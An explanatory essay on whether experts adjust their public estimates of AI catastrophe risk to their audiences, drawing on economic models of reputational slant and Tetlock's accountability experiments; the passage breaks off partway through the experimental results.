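# Do experts adjust their stated probabilities to their listeners? Accountability, audience tuning and public estimates of AI risk

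## What it means to adjust a probability to an audience

Experts who state a probability in public usually know something about their listeners, and may adjust the figure, or the words around it, to suit them. People are especially likely to suspect this of estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, because nobody can check them. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on the social network X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

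Most observers saw the reply as either a communications gaffe or deliberate fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. It came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) develops the marketing reading, arguing that a machine powerful enough to destroy everyone is also worth a huge share of society's resources. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reports that the warning might complicate the offering, which would count against that reading. Some people believed the warning. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, took it as an admission of recklessness and wanted Congress to act. Contrary to the marketing reading, Coxon had already claimed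 that many executives and senior researchers voice fear in private but soften their phrasing for the press "to sound sensible".

Each of these accounts, apart from Newport's, implies something about how Hubinger adjusted to his audience. If the post was a gaffe, he spoke to the public as he would to colleagues and adjusted too little. If it was marketing, he adjusted upward for investors. If Coxon is right, the usual adjustment is downward, and Hubinger for once did not make it. One figure from one person is consistent with all three. The effect on the share offering does not show which is correct either, because a statement can hurt a company that its author meant to help. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon told Axios he had left two months before his equity would have vested and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This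 is some evidence about Coxon's motives but hardly any about Hubinger's.

### Credence before and after speaking

Adjusting a probability to an audience involves three quantities. The *private credence* is the probability the speaker actually holds before speaking. The *stated probability* is the figure the speaker gives to the audience. The *later credence* is the probability the speaker holds afterwards. A speaker who adjusts to an audience states a probability that differs from his or her private credence. If speaking also changes the speaker's mind, the later credence moves toward the stated probability. Outsiders see only the stated probability and can only infer the credences.

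People may adjust what they say even off the record. Axios reporters who had spent months speaking with dozens of people inside the AI companies found them "increasingly spooked". That is some evidence of their private views, but a reporter is an audience too, and so is a colleague. Private credence also isn't always a precise number. Inside a laboratory, according to Axios, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone whose honest answer is "somewhere between 5% and 30%" could tell one group 10% and another 25% without saying anything she disbelieves. This mild adjustment is probably easier to fall into than lying, and harder to detect.

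Psychologists use *accountability* to mean the expectation of having to justify one's judgment to someone. Its effect may depend greatly on whether the speaker faces a *known-view audience*, whose opinion on the matter the speaker knows or can guess beforehand, or an *unknown-view audience*, whose opinion the speaker cannot guess. The speaker can shift a judgment toward the audience's opinion only in the first case.

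Speakers on AI risk often know their audience's views in advance. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry professionals 3.57. The exact gap is unreliable because safety researchers made up less than a tenth of the sample, but a speaker who knows which group is listening can still make a fair guess at its opinion.

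A post on X is a harder case. Hubinger was answering a former colleague, and his readers would have included many people in his own field. Coxon's post then passed 110 million views, and the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for an AI treaty, as the broadcaster Gaydio reported. Investors were also listening, and *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) points out that Anthropic will have to describe its risks to them in a share prospectus. No single estimate could have pleased all of these people, and it is unclear which of them Hubinger had in mind.

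*Audience tuning* is shaping a message to fit the audience's attitude, by changing a figure, its wording or whether a figure is given. In the *saying-is-believing effect*, the speaker's own memory or impression later shifts toward the tuned message. Tuning can occur without this effect. For example, a speaker may adjust a number for a committee without changing her own belief.

### Three forms of tuning

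The simplest way to adjust a probability to an audience is to change only the number. A speaker with a private credence of 20% might say 10% to sceptics, or 30% to people who are already worried. A speaker can also adjust less noticeably by choosing a lower bound to suit the audience. Hubinger's "greater than 10%", for example, is true of a person who believes 11% and of a person who believes 60%.

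A speaker can also keep the number and change the event or the deadline. The popular term *p(doom)*, an informal name for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, makes this easy because it has no fixed definition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a figure that Axios sets beside Hubinger's. Things could go really badly without killing everyone, so the two men may not disagree. The deadline can change just as easily. Coxon wrote of "the end of the decade", while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to September 2036. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attached Hubinger's number to Coxon's name and deadline. A speaker could make the same change this reporter made, and few listeners would notice.

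Finally, a speaker can describe a risk without giving a number. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke of a "non-zero chance" that AI could kill everyone, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*. The phrase is consistent with a credence of one in a million or one in two. This doesn't show that Clark was tuning his words to his audience, since he may have no number in mind or may think that numbers on this subject are misleading.

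That last possibility deserves some weight, because tuning a statement to an audience need not distort it. The same Axios article observes that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug, so a figure that specialists read as an expression of uncertainty alarms other people. A speaker who wants both groups to end up with the same belief may have to talk to them differently. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that Hubinger later added that the risk from present models is low, a qualification that people who already took this for granted would not have needed.

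### When one speaker gives two figures

Suppose a researcher tells a Senate committee in March that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%. In June she tells the host of a podcast for people worried about AI that it is 25%. The senators are sceptical of the risk and the host is not, so she gave the lower figure to the more sceptical audience. Tuning would explain the difference, but so would several other things.

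She may have learned something between March and June. New evidence is the most legitimate reason to change an estimate, and three months can bring a lot of it in AI. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, is a real example over a longer period. *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) reported his estimate for an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. By November 2026, he was putting the chance of disaster at 50% if development presses ahead as fast as possible, as paraphrased in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026). More than three years of AI progress separate the two estimates. The later one also has a condition that the earlier one, as reported, did not, and "disaster" may cover more than mass death, so a comparison like this can't isolate the effect of an audience.

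Another possibility is that the committee and the host asked her different questions. In *My views on “doom”*, Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2023), remarked that there are many versions of the question about a really bad outcome from AI. In that one post, he gave the same readers different probabilities for different events, including 46% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI and 22% for an AI takeover. Wording can also affect survey answers. In a 2022 poll of machine-learning researchers that Nolan describes, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI advances, and 10% when the question concerned humans losing control of advanced systems. Nolan calls the second figure close to Hubinger's, although his had a ten-year deadline and the survey question, as she reports it, had none. Simon Fraser University's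 chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* comes with a warning against comparing the estimates directly, because their conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom vary.

This explanation overlaps with tuning, and the difference depends on who chose the question. If the senators asked about extinction by 2036 and the host asked about any permanent loss of control, our researcher just answered each question. If both asked vaguely about "doom" and she chose the narrower event for the sceptical senators, she tuned her answer. Readers can often tell which happened from a transcript, but almost never from a percentage quoted in a news story.

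Rounding can explain smaller gaps. Someone with a credence of 12% or 13% can say "about 10%" one day and "about 15%" the next. Rounding alone would explain a change from 10% to 25% only if she thought in very coarse steps. But if she said "at least 10%" in March, that is consistent with 25%.

The subtlest alternative is that one figure takes other people's opinions into account and the other doesn't. A person's *independent impression* is the probability she would give from her own reasoning, before allowing for what others think. Her *all-things-considered estimate* is the one she gives after allowing for it. Suppose her own arguments lead her to 25%, but she settles on 10% after giving some weight to the views of many people she respects who are far less worried. Both numbers are sincere. A host who wants to hear her arguments might naturally elicit the 25%, and a committee that wants advice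 should get the 10%. Here too, she would be tuning if she chose which figure to give based on her listeners' attitude rather than the purpose of the question.

A collection of quotations is not enough to separate these explanations. That would take an experiment that randomly assigns experts to audiences, asks them all the same question with the same deadline at the same time, and clearly requests one kind of estimate. Nobody appears to have run that experiment on AI experts.

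### Measuring a shift, and why nobody can score it

Percentage points are a poor measure of how far a speaker has moved. Going from 1% to 16% and going from 50% to 65% are both shifts of 15 points, yet the former is a far more drastic change of opinion. The usual remedy is *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. For the researcher's two statements:

- 10% gives ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20
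- 25% gives ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10

She moved by 1.10 in log-odds, because her odds tripled from 1:9 to 1:3. A speaker who went from 50% to 75% would have moved by the same amount. The scale can also measure the effect of changing a deadline. If the danger were spread evenly over Hubinger's ten years, an assumption he did not make, a 10% chance by September 2036 would imply about 4.4% by the end of 2030. Keeping the 10% but moving the deadline to the end of 2030 would therefore raise the claim by about 0.9, nearly as much as the researcher's whole shift. "Non-zero" cannot be converted to log-odds because it doesn't specify a probability.

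Measuring the shift between two stated probabilities does not show which was more accurate. For rain forecasts, accuracy can be checked in two ways. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about seventy of them. One can also square the difference between each forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and average the results. This average is called the Brier score, and lower is better. Both methods need many forecasts of the same kind and a record of the outcomes.

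Extinction can happen at most once, so there is no run of cases in which to check whether "10%" comes true a tenth of the time. Forecasts of it can also be scored only if humanity survives. If humanity is still here in September 2036, a forecast of 25% will earn a penalty of 0.0625, a forecast of 10% a penalty of 0.01, and a forecast of 1% a penalty of 0.0001. Every recorded score will therefore favor the lowest forecast, whatever the real risk was. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects on related grounds that the public takes a figure like Hubinger's as an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting such an event. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to confident low figures. It also implies that a speaker's reputation rests on something other than accuracy.

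The economics columnist Tim Harford, writing in September 2026, explains that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, dealt with vague expert predictions by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford finds waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone will die. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that Tetlock has joined, tries to get round this problem by having AI systems forecast harms of increasing size, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. Time will show whether the forecasts of smaller harms are accurate. The forecast chance of AI killing about a billion people is under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Even if the forecasts of small losses prove accurate, people will have to judge how far that accuracy extends to the largest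 ones, and they have no record to guide that judgment.

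## Models of why an expert would move a figure toward listeners

Listeners who cannot check a forecast against the outcome can still judge the forecaster by whether she agrees with them. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) presents an economic model of this behaviour among newspaper readers and other news audiences, but the argument also applies to any expert who wants people to think her well informed. A reader who considers cold fusion very unlikely will reasonably suspect a newspaper of poor judgment if it reports that scientists have achieved it. An editor who expects this reaction has a reason to drop the story even if he believes it.

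Readers in this model care only about the truth, and they revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a *prior* (what one believed beforehand) with new evidence. The newspaper wants only the profits that come with a reputation for accuracy. It still slants its reports, and everyone involved can end up worse off.

### Judging an expert whose reports nobody checks

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some technology is dangerous. An expert studies it and reports either "dangerous" or "safe". The listener thinks the expert is equally likely to be someone who is always right or someone who is right 95% of the time, whether the technology is dangerous or safe. The listener assumes every report is honest and never finds out whether it was correct.

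By the listener's lights, the two kinds of expert would say "dangerous" at different rates:

- A perfect expert says it only when there is danger, so 10% of the time.
- An imperfect expert says it in 95% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones: 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14% of the time.

Many of the imperfect expert's warnings are false alarms, so a warning is a mild sign of imperfection. A perfect expert would warn 10% of the time and an imperfect one 14% of the time, so a warning lowers the listener's belief that this expert is perfect from 50% to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.14), or about 42%. A perfect expert would say "safe" 90% of the time and an imperfect one 86% of the time, so hearing "safe" raises the belief from 50% to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.86), or about 51%.

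Suppose an expert who knows she is imperfect starts from the same 10% and finds evidence of danger. Such evidence turns up in 14% of all cases, and in 9.5% of all cases it turns up and the danger is real. She should now put the probability of danger at 0.095/0.14, or about 68%, but the listener will think better of her if she says "safe".

If the truth always comes out, honesty wins. A perfect expert is never wrong, so a wrong report cuts her reputation to zero. A correct one raises it to 1/(1 + 0.95), or about 51%. Her expected reputation is then:

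- for "dangerous", 0.679 × 0.513 = about 0.35
- for "safe", 0.321 × 0.513 = about 0.16

Most real cases fall between these extremes, with some chance *c* that listeners learn the truth while the expert still cares what they think. Without a check, saying "safe" gains her 0.5114 − 0.4167 = 0.0947. With one, it costs her 0.3480 − 0.1648 = 0.1832. She breaks even when (1 − *c*) × 0.0947 = *c* × 0.1832, which gives *c* = 0.34. If the chance of a check is below about 34%, she does better by hiding her evidence. (This sum treats every point of reputation as equally valuable to her.)

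If the listener starts at 90% and no one checks the expert's report, the incentive reverses. A perfect expert would say "dangerous" 90% of the time and an imperfect one 86%, so saying "dangerous" raises the expert's reputation to 51% and saying "safe" lowers it to 42%. An expert who found evidence of danger can simply report it, but one whose evidence points to safety would gain by saying "dangerous" anyway. If that second expert started from 10%, he now puts the danger at about 0.6%. Because he is so sure, a smaller chance of a check, about 16%, is enough to keep him honest.

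Gentzkow and Shapiro start by assuming that people rate a source by how well it fits what they already think, and this assumption has good support. They cite an experiment in which people found studies of the death penalty more convincing when the results matched their own views, and another in which scientists did much the same with research on a disputed question. In a survey they report, nearly 30% of conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News told them, against less than 15% of liberals, and the pattern was reversed for National Public Radio. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that a perfectly rational listener would behave similarly, though psychologists often treat such results as a failure of reasoning.

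### Why questions without a score favour tuning

The 34% threshold comes from one invented example, but slant generally shrinks in the model as checks become more likely. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect little slant in forecasts of weather, sport or share prices. They expect more in reports on a foreign war, the effects of tax policies or the evidence on global warming, where outcomes are hard to observe or come long after the report. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are an extreme case. A researcher who gives a figure for 2036 may face a hiring committee, a funder or a Senate staffer within months, so the chance that her figure will be checked in time to affect her career is close to zero.

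Even the eventual check will be weak. Suppose one expert gives a 25% chance of human extinction within ten years, another gives 1%, and a listener thinks each equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the ten years, her belief in the first expert should fall only from 50% to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.99), or 43%. That is about as much as the word "dangerous" changed his reputation in the example above.

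Checking forecasts against outcomes favours low figures, because if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to fault the experts who gave them. This should make experts more inclined to lower their figures for a sceptical audience and less inclined to raise them for a worried one.

In the newspaper market, slant falls as the number of independent firms rises, because a rival that learns the truth can expose a slanted story. Adding firms under one owner has no such effect, because they confirm one another's stories. But the rivals in this part of the model learn the truth with certainty, and no rival expert knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe. A listener would judge a second expert's estimate the same way as the first, by comparing it with her prior.

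An expert has less reason to tune her estimate when her audience is mixed. Suppose half the listeners start at 10% and half at 90%. Either word now pleases one half and disappoints the other, and her average reputation comes to about 46% whichever she chooses. Any chance of a check, however small, then gives her a reason to be honest. A public post that reaches both sceptics and worriers should therefore contain less tuning than remarks to a like-minded room. But audiences sort themselves, and Gentzkow and Shapiro show that a market can also settle into a state where each side reads its own outlet and each outlet slants toward its readers. A podcast for people who worry about AI and another for people who find the worry absurd would fit that description well.

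### A superior's opinion as the yardstick

An employee has a more direct reason to agree with a supervisor, who can withhold a bonus, than a newspaper has to agree with its readers, who can only stop reading. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models firms that pay workers based on a superior's subjective evaluation. The firm wants the worker to put effort into gathering information but cannot measure the results objectively, so the supervisor compares the worker's report with his own information. A worker who expects this will move her report toward what she thinks he believes.

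Tying workers' pay closely to their evaluations makes them work harder but report less honestly. Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay altogether to keep reports honest. Workers' desire to conform also makes senior managers more likely to make decisions themselves, because workers' advice adds less to what those managers already think.

In this model, the worker moves her report toward the supervisor's opinion only if she has some idea what it is. If she has none, her best guess of his opinion is her own honest estimate, because both of them are looking at the same world, so reporting what she believes is also the best way to match him. Self-interest is therefore enough to explain why known-view and unknown-view audiences have different effects. Tetlock's psychological account of accountability draws a similar distinction but explains it by people's wish for approval.

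Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that firms must choose between effort and truthful reports. They show that an optimally designed contract can get both from a worker. The objection is sound, but it helps little with public statements about AI risk, because a senator has no contract with a witness and a podcast host can hardly design one for a guest.

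### When listeners do see the outcome

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) found in *Reputational cheap talk* that checking an expert's report against the outcome usually does not solve the problem. (Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they take no money or effort to send.) In the paper's model, the expert doesn't know how good she is, unlike the expert in the example above. She receives some private evidence, makes a report and cares only about seeming well informed. The evaluator always sees the outcome before judging her.

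In the simplest version, with two outcomes and two possible reports, the expert is honest only if her average accuracy is at least as high as the prior probability of the likelier outcome. Suppose the sceptical listener again puts the probability of danger at 10%, and the expert is right 85% of the time on average. Evidence of danger raises her own estimate to 0.085/0.22, or about 39%. Safety is still more likely, so she says "safe" to have the best chance of being right, and the listener never learns of her evidence. The earlier expert avoided this only because she was far more accurate.

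When experts can report any number in a continuous range, some distortion is almost unavoidable. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) describes the incentive for a forecaster whose market expects honesty. For example, if everyone's prior forecast for inflation is 2%, an analyst's private evidence points to 4%, and the two are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 3%. People will later judge her evidence by its distance from actual inflation, which she expects to be 3%, so she would like them to think that her evidence pointed to 3%. An honest analyst with that evidence would forecast 2.5%, so she says 2.5%. This is half a point closer to the prior than her honest forecast, which had already given the prior its proper weight.

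An analyst in this position moves toward the audience because an estimate far from common opinion is more likely to look as if it came from bad evidence, not because she wants to please anybody. In this model, it doesn't matter whether she wants a good reputation in absolute terms or only a better one than her rivals, as long as the experts' evidence is independent and the rewards vary smoothly with reputation.

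If the market knows all this, it will no longer take 2.5% at face value, so the shading stops working and the expert can communicate only vaguely. In an earlier version of the theory, *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999) concluded that the expert can credibly convey the direction of her information but not its intensity. A committee that hears "25%" from a witness could then safely infer that she is more worried than people generally are, but could infer little from her choice of 25% over 20% or 40%.

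In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in a laboratory. Some participants reported on an uncertain state of the world, and others rated how well informed the reporters were. Reporters told the truth more often when the state was more uncertain, as the theory implies, because no answer was then obviously safe. They also told the truth more often when evaluators expected them to. Other behaviour departed from the standard theory, so the models are better read as describing the pressures on a speaker than as predicting exactly what she will say.

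### Moving away from the answer that looks biased

The experts considered so far worry about seeming ignorant. A speaker may worry more about seeming partisan, which can push her away from her audience's view. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, imagines a social scientist who is not a racist and thinks affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she tells a policy-maker so, he will think it more likely that she is a racist and will discount her advice on other matters too. She may therefore recommend a policy she believes is mistaken. She has reason to do this even if she is neither vain nor careerist, because she expects to have useful advice in future and wants him to listen to it.

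The formal model has two periods. In each, the truth takes one of two values with equal probability, and the adviser has some evidence about it. A good adviser wants what the decision-maker wants, while a biased one always pushes the same way. To put this in terms of risk, suppose a legislator thinks it equally likely that a witness is honest or a campaigner who calls every technology dangerous. The honest witness's evidence is right 75% of the time and, for now, she reports it truthfully. After the hearing the legislator finds out whether the technology was dangerous, and updates his belief that she is honest as follows:

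- She said "safe": 100%, even if she was wrong, since a campaigner would never have said it.
- She said "dangerous" and was right: 0.75/(0.75 + 1) = 43%.
- She said "dangerous" and was wrong: 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 20%.

In Morris's model, even a correct warning lowers the witness's reputation, whereas in Gentzkow and Shapiro's, checking the facts restores honesty. If she cares enough about later hearings, she will sometimes say "safe" when her evidence points to danger. If she cares about them much more than about this one, the legislator can learn nothing from her. The pressure is therefore strongest when the current decision is comparatively unimportant, which limits the damage.

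The direction in which an expert moves her figure depends on the bias her listeners suspect, whatever their own estimate of the risk. Investors might put the chance of AI catastrophe at 2% but suspect company researchers of hiding dangers. A researcher who privately agrees with the 2% may then say 5% to show that she isn't covering for her employer, moving away from her audience's estimate. An alignment researcher facing a worried audience that is tired of alarmists has the opposite reason, to go below its estimate. In either case, comparing the speaker's figure with her listeners' opinion would not reveal that she was adjusting it to counter their suspicions.

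Employees of AI companies are suspected both of exaggerating the danger and of understating it. Some people took Hubinger's "greater than 10%" for marketing, while Coxon accused his former colleagues of softening the danger. Morris considers advisers who face opposite suspicions like these. If only two reports are possible, the suspicions cancel out and an honest adviser can tell the truth. On a finer scale, he expects reports to bunch in the middle. A figure like 10% might appeal to an expert who wants to avoid both suspicions, although some people give that figure because they believe it.

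An adviser who values telling the truth for its own sake is more likely to stand out from biased advisers. One who can prove what evidence she saw has no difficulty standing out, so Morris's theory applies to "soft" information such as expert judgment, and an estimate of p(doom) is very soft. Political correctness can also be harmless, when speakers only change their vocabulary and listeners decode it. *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) starts from Morris's theory to explain why "politically incorrect" remarks so often come from professionals.

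### Legislators, investors and peers

None of these economists wrote about AI experts, so what follows is inference from their models. Morris did consider similar listeners, including an official whose expert adviser may favour a special interest, an investor whose adviser may want to offload stock, and a journal editor whose referee may have an ideological bias.

| What the speaker cares about | Legislators | Investors | Peers |
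|---|---|---|---|
| Seeming accurate to people who cannot check (Gentzkow and Shapiro's model) | Toward the committee's view; little movement if members are evenly split | Toward investors' view of catastrophe; less slant on next year's revenue, which they will see | Toward the group's view: higher among safety researchers, lower among sceptical engineers |
| The approval of someone with power over her (Prendergast's model) | Toward a chair who controls an appointment or grant | Toward a large backer with known opinions | Toward a senior colleague who decides on jobs |
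| Seeming accurate once the outcome is known (Ottaviani and Sørensen's model) | Toward the generally accepted figure, or a vague answer such as "above 10%" | The same, with more precision where no figure is yet expected | The same, except for speakers confident of their own ability, who may exaggerate |
| Not seeming biased (Morris's model) | Away from the figure a lobbyist would give | Away from the figure a salesman would give | Away from the figure a partisan in the field's quarrels would give |

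Peers may be better able than other listeners to check an expert's reasoning. They can spot a bad inference and ask what evidence lies behind an argument, which should discourage crude tuning. But they cannot tell from this whether 10% was the right answer, and a peer who finds the conclusion implausible will probably look harder for a mistake. A speaker can also often predict peers' views from the field they work in, as the gap in Field's survey suggests.

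For many real audiences, the models make the same prediction. Every row of the table predicts that a witness will give a low figure to sceptical senators who suspect her of alarmism, so her low figure would not show which pressure produced it. The predictions differ when the listeners' opinion and their suspicion push the figure in opposite directions, as with the investors who doubt both the risk and the company's candour. A high figure there would indicate that suspicion of bias matters more, and a low one that fit with the audience's prior does.

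### Listeners who discount what they hear

In the worked example, the listener naively took each report as honest. A less naive listener would know that imperfect experts have a reason to tell her "safe". Economists look for an *equilibrium*, a state in which listeners correctly anticipate how speakers behave and no speaker gains by behaving differently. In the unchecked case, with a listener who starts at 10%, Gentzkow and Shapiro's formula implies that imperfect experts say "safe" 29% of the times they would honestly say "dangerous". This lowers their warnings from 14% of reports to 10%, the same as for perfect experts. Warnings then no longer hurt an expert's reputation, so imperfect experts gain nothing by hiding more of them. They replace only about 6% of warnings if the listener starts at 30%, and none if she starts at 50%.

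After hearing "safe", the wiser listener still puts the chance of danger at 1.8%, compared with 0.3% if all experts were honest. After hearing "dangerous", she puts it at 84%, slightly above the 81% that honest reporting would justify, because experts now issue warnings less freely. Weighted by how likely each report is, her beliefs average exactly 10%, where she started, so tuning does not mislead her on average. But she is less reassured by "safe" than she would be if all experts were honest, and she cannot tell when an imperfect expert has suppressed a true warning.

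Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that rational listeners correct for any attempt to bias reports uniformly in one direction, but that information is still lost. This counts against the worry that a whole profession could fool everyone by lowering its public estimates of AI risk. Those estimates may still carry less information than they appear to.

It is unclear how far real audiences discount tuned figures. To do so, a listener has to know whom the speaker was addressing and what the speaker thought they believed. Headlines leave this out. A person who reads that a researcher puts the risk at 10% doesn't know whether he said it to worried colleagues or to a sceptical minister, and so can't tell whether to adjust it up or down. Discounting can also distort honest estimates. If senators assume that every witness from a safety organisation doubles her figure, they will take a witness who says 20%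 and believes it to mean 10%.

### Speakers who want to persuade, or to be noticed

Most people who warn about AI want listeners to act, and they might accept a worse reputation in return, but this needn't make them more candid. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an agent who recommends one of several projects to a listener who can also reject them all. Both agree about which project is better, but the agent gives no weight to the listener's benefit from rejecting everything. When that benefit is moderate, the agent leans toward the project that looks better to the listener, even in cases where both would prefer another. Similarly, a speaker who wants a safety bill passed may say 10% instead of 30% if she thinks the higher figure would make senators stop listening.

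An expert who wants to persuade may also overstate his probability. Suppose a listener starts at 5% and moves halfway, in log-odds, toward the expert's figure. If he believes 20% and tells her so, she will end up at about 10%. To bring her to 20%, he has to say 54%. A listener who notices this will presumably give him less weight next time. So the wish to persuade, unlike the wish to seem accurate, doesn't generally predict which way an expert will shift his figure. The direction depends on whether he expects a high figure to raise listeners' estimates or to make them dismiss him.

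Forecasters who want fame can also have a reason to state extreme figures. Ottaviani and Sørensen analysed contests in which only the most accurate forecaster wins, like those that newspapers run for economists. A forecaster who departs from the consensus is seldom right, but when she is, she shares the credit with far fewer people. In equilibrium, contestants put more weight on their private evidence than honest forecasters would, and some data on professional forecasts fit this pattern. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines this motive with reputation and bias in a single framework, which is sensible because one person can easily have all three.

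The contest explanation does not fit extinction well, because the prize goes to a forecaster whom events have proved right, and nobody will award one for correctly predicting extinction. A different mechanism from Ottaviani and Sørensen may fit better. Experts with better evidence have reason to move further from common opinion, so an expert who knows her own ability can advertise it with a bold estimate. They observe that this exaggeration persists in a related model where the evaluator never sees the outcome, although the expert in that model makes the decision herself instead of advising. On this account, an AI researcher who says 90% or 0.01% may be partly telling listeners how much she knows.

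Speakers who want an audience have a reason to give more extreme figures even when there is no forecasting contest. Coxon's warning reached a huge public, and a post that put the risk at 3% with wide error bars surely would not have. Journalists and podcast hosts also have a reason to choose people whose figures are already extreme, so the public would hear many extreme estimates even if no expert ever changed a number to get on the air.

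## Experiments on accountability to known and unknown audiences

Even when an expert could gain by moving her estimate toward her listeners' views, as the economic models imply, she may not do it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people adjust their stated opinions to their audience. Typically, the experimenter tells some participants that they will have to justify their opinions to somebody, promises others anonymity, and compares the two groups' answers. The clearest results concern attitudes, such as views on whether the death penalty is fair. In some experiments, participants made numerical predictions instead, but the psychologists mostly wanted to know whether accountability improves accuracy, so they did not vary what the audience believed.

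### Tetlock's social contingency model

By the mid-1980s, experiments on accountability seemed to contradict each other. Negotiators who had to answer to the people they represented took a hard line and had more trouble reaching a compromise. In a study by Fox and Staw, decision makers with little job security and a sceptical board were the most likely to commit more resources to a failing policy. But in other experiments, people weighed evidence more carefully when they expected to explain their judgments.

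Tetlock proposed his *social contingency model* in 1985 to explain when each response occurs. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, describe the model and test it. They assume that people save mental effort where they can. How someone copes with having to justify a judgment then depends on whether she knows the listener's view and whether she has already taken a position:

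- If she knows the listener's view and has no position to defend, she adopts something close to that view. This spares her the work of weighing the arguments. Tetlock calls it the *acceptability heuristic*.
- If she doesn't know the listener's view and has no position to defend, that short cut is closed. She tries to think of the objections a critic might raise, which Tetlock calls *preemptive self-criticism*.
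- If she has already taken a position, changing it would make her look weak. She spends her effort on reasons why she was right, which Tetlock calls *defensive bolstering*.

People can also combine these responses. Someone facing a stranger might guess the stranger's opinion, move toward it and also think through the objections, ending up with a complicated view near the middle. Someone facing a known critic might take the critic's arguments seriously enough to change her mind.

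In Prendergast's model of "yes men", a worker who does not know her supervisor's opinion reports honestly. Tetlock's model implies that she will also think harder before she reports, so an audience whose views are unknown could improve her estimate as well as leave it undistorted.

### Students facing liberals and conservatives

Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises an early test that Tetlock published in 1983. People who expected to justify themselves to someone they knew to be liberal or conservative shifted their stated positions toward that person's, and their thinking became no more complex. People who didn't know the other person's views didn't shift, but they thought in more complex ways. Among people who knew the other person's views, those who resisted shifting thought in more complex ways than those who shifted.

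The 1989 experiment repeated this comparison and also tested the effect of taking a position first. Tetlock and his colleagues randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups and asked for their opinions on affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. They promised some participants complete anonymity. The others expected to explain their opinions to another participant on tape. Some of this second group knew nothing about their partner's views, some expected a consistent liberal and some expected a consistent conservative.

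All the participants learned about the discussion before giving any opinion. Half then spent five minutes writing their thoughts on the issues before rating each policy, while the other half rated the policies first and wrote their thoughts afterwards.

The ratings used seven-point scales such as "unfair" to "fair", which the researchers averaged so that a higher number meant a more liberal attitude. Coders also scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for *integrative complexity*, meaning how far a person recognises different sides of an issue and connects them. A flat statement that the death penalty is barbaric scored 1. Someone torn between the horror of some crimes and the danger of executing an innocent person scored 3. A score of 5 required some judgment about how the considerations fit together. The average results were:

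| Expected partner | Attitude (thoughts first) | Attitude (rating first) | Complexity (thoughts first) | Complexity (rating first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those expecting a liberal partner gave ratings 0.69 points more liberal than the anonymous group, and those expecting a conservative partner gave ratings 0.43 points more conservative. With about 41 people in each group, the reported test statistics imply shifts of roughly 0.76 and 0.60 standard deviations, which are sizeable for a short conversation with a stranger. People who didn't know their partner's views gave nearly the same ratings as the anonymous group. Their thoughts averaged 2.05 for complexity, about half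 a point higher than the anonymous group's but still well short of clearly acknowledging two sides.

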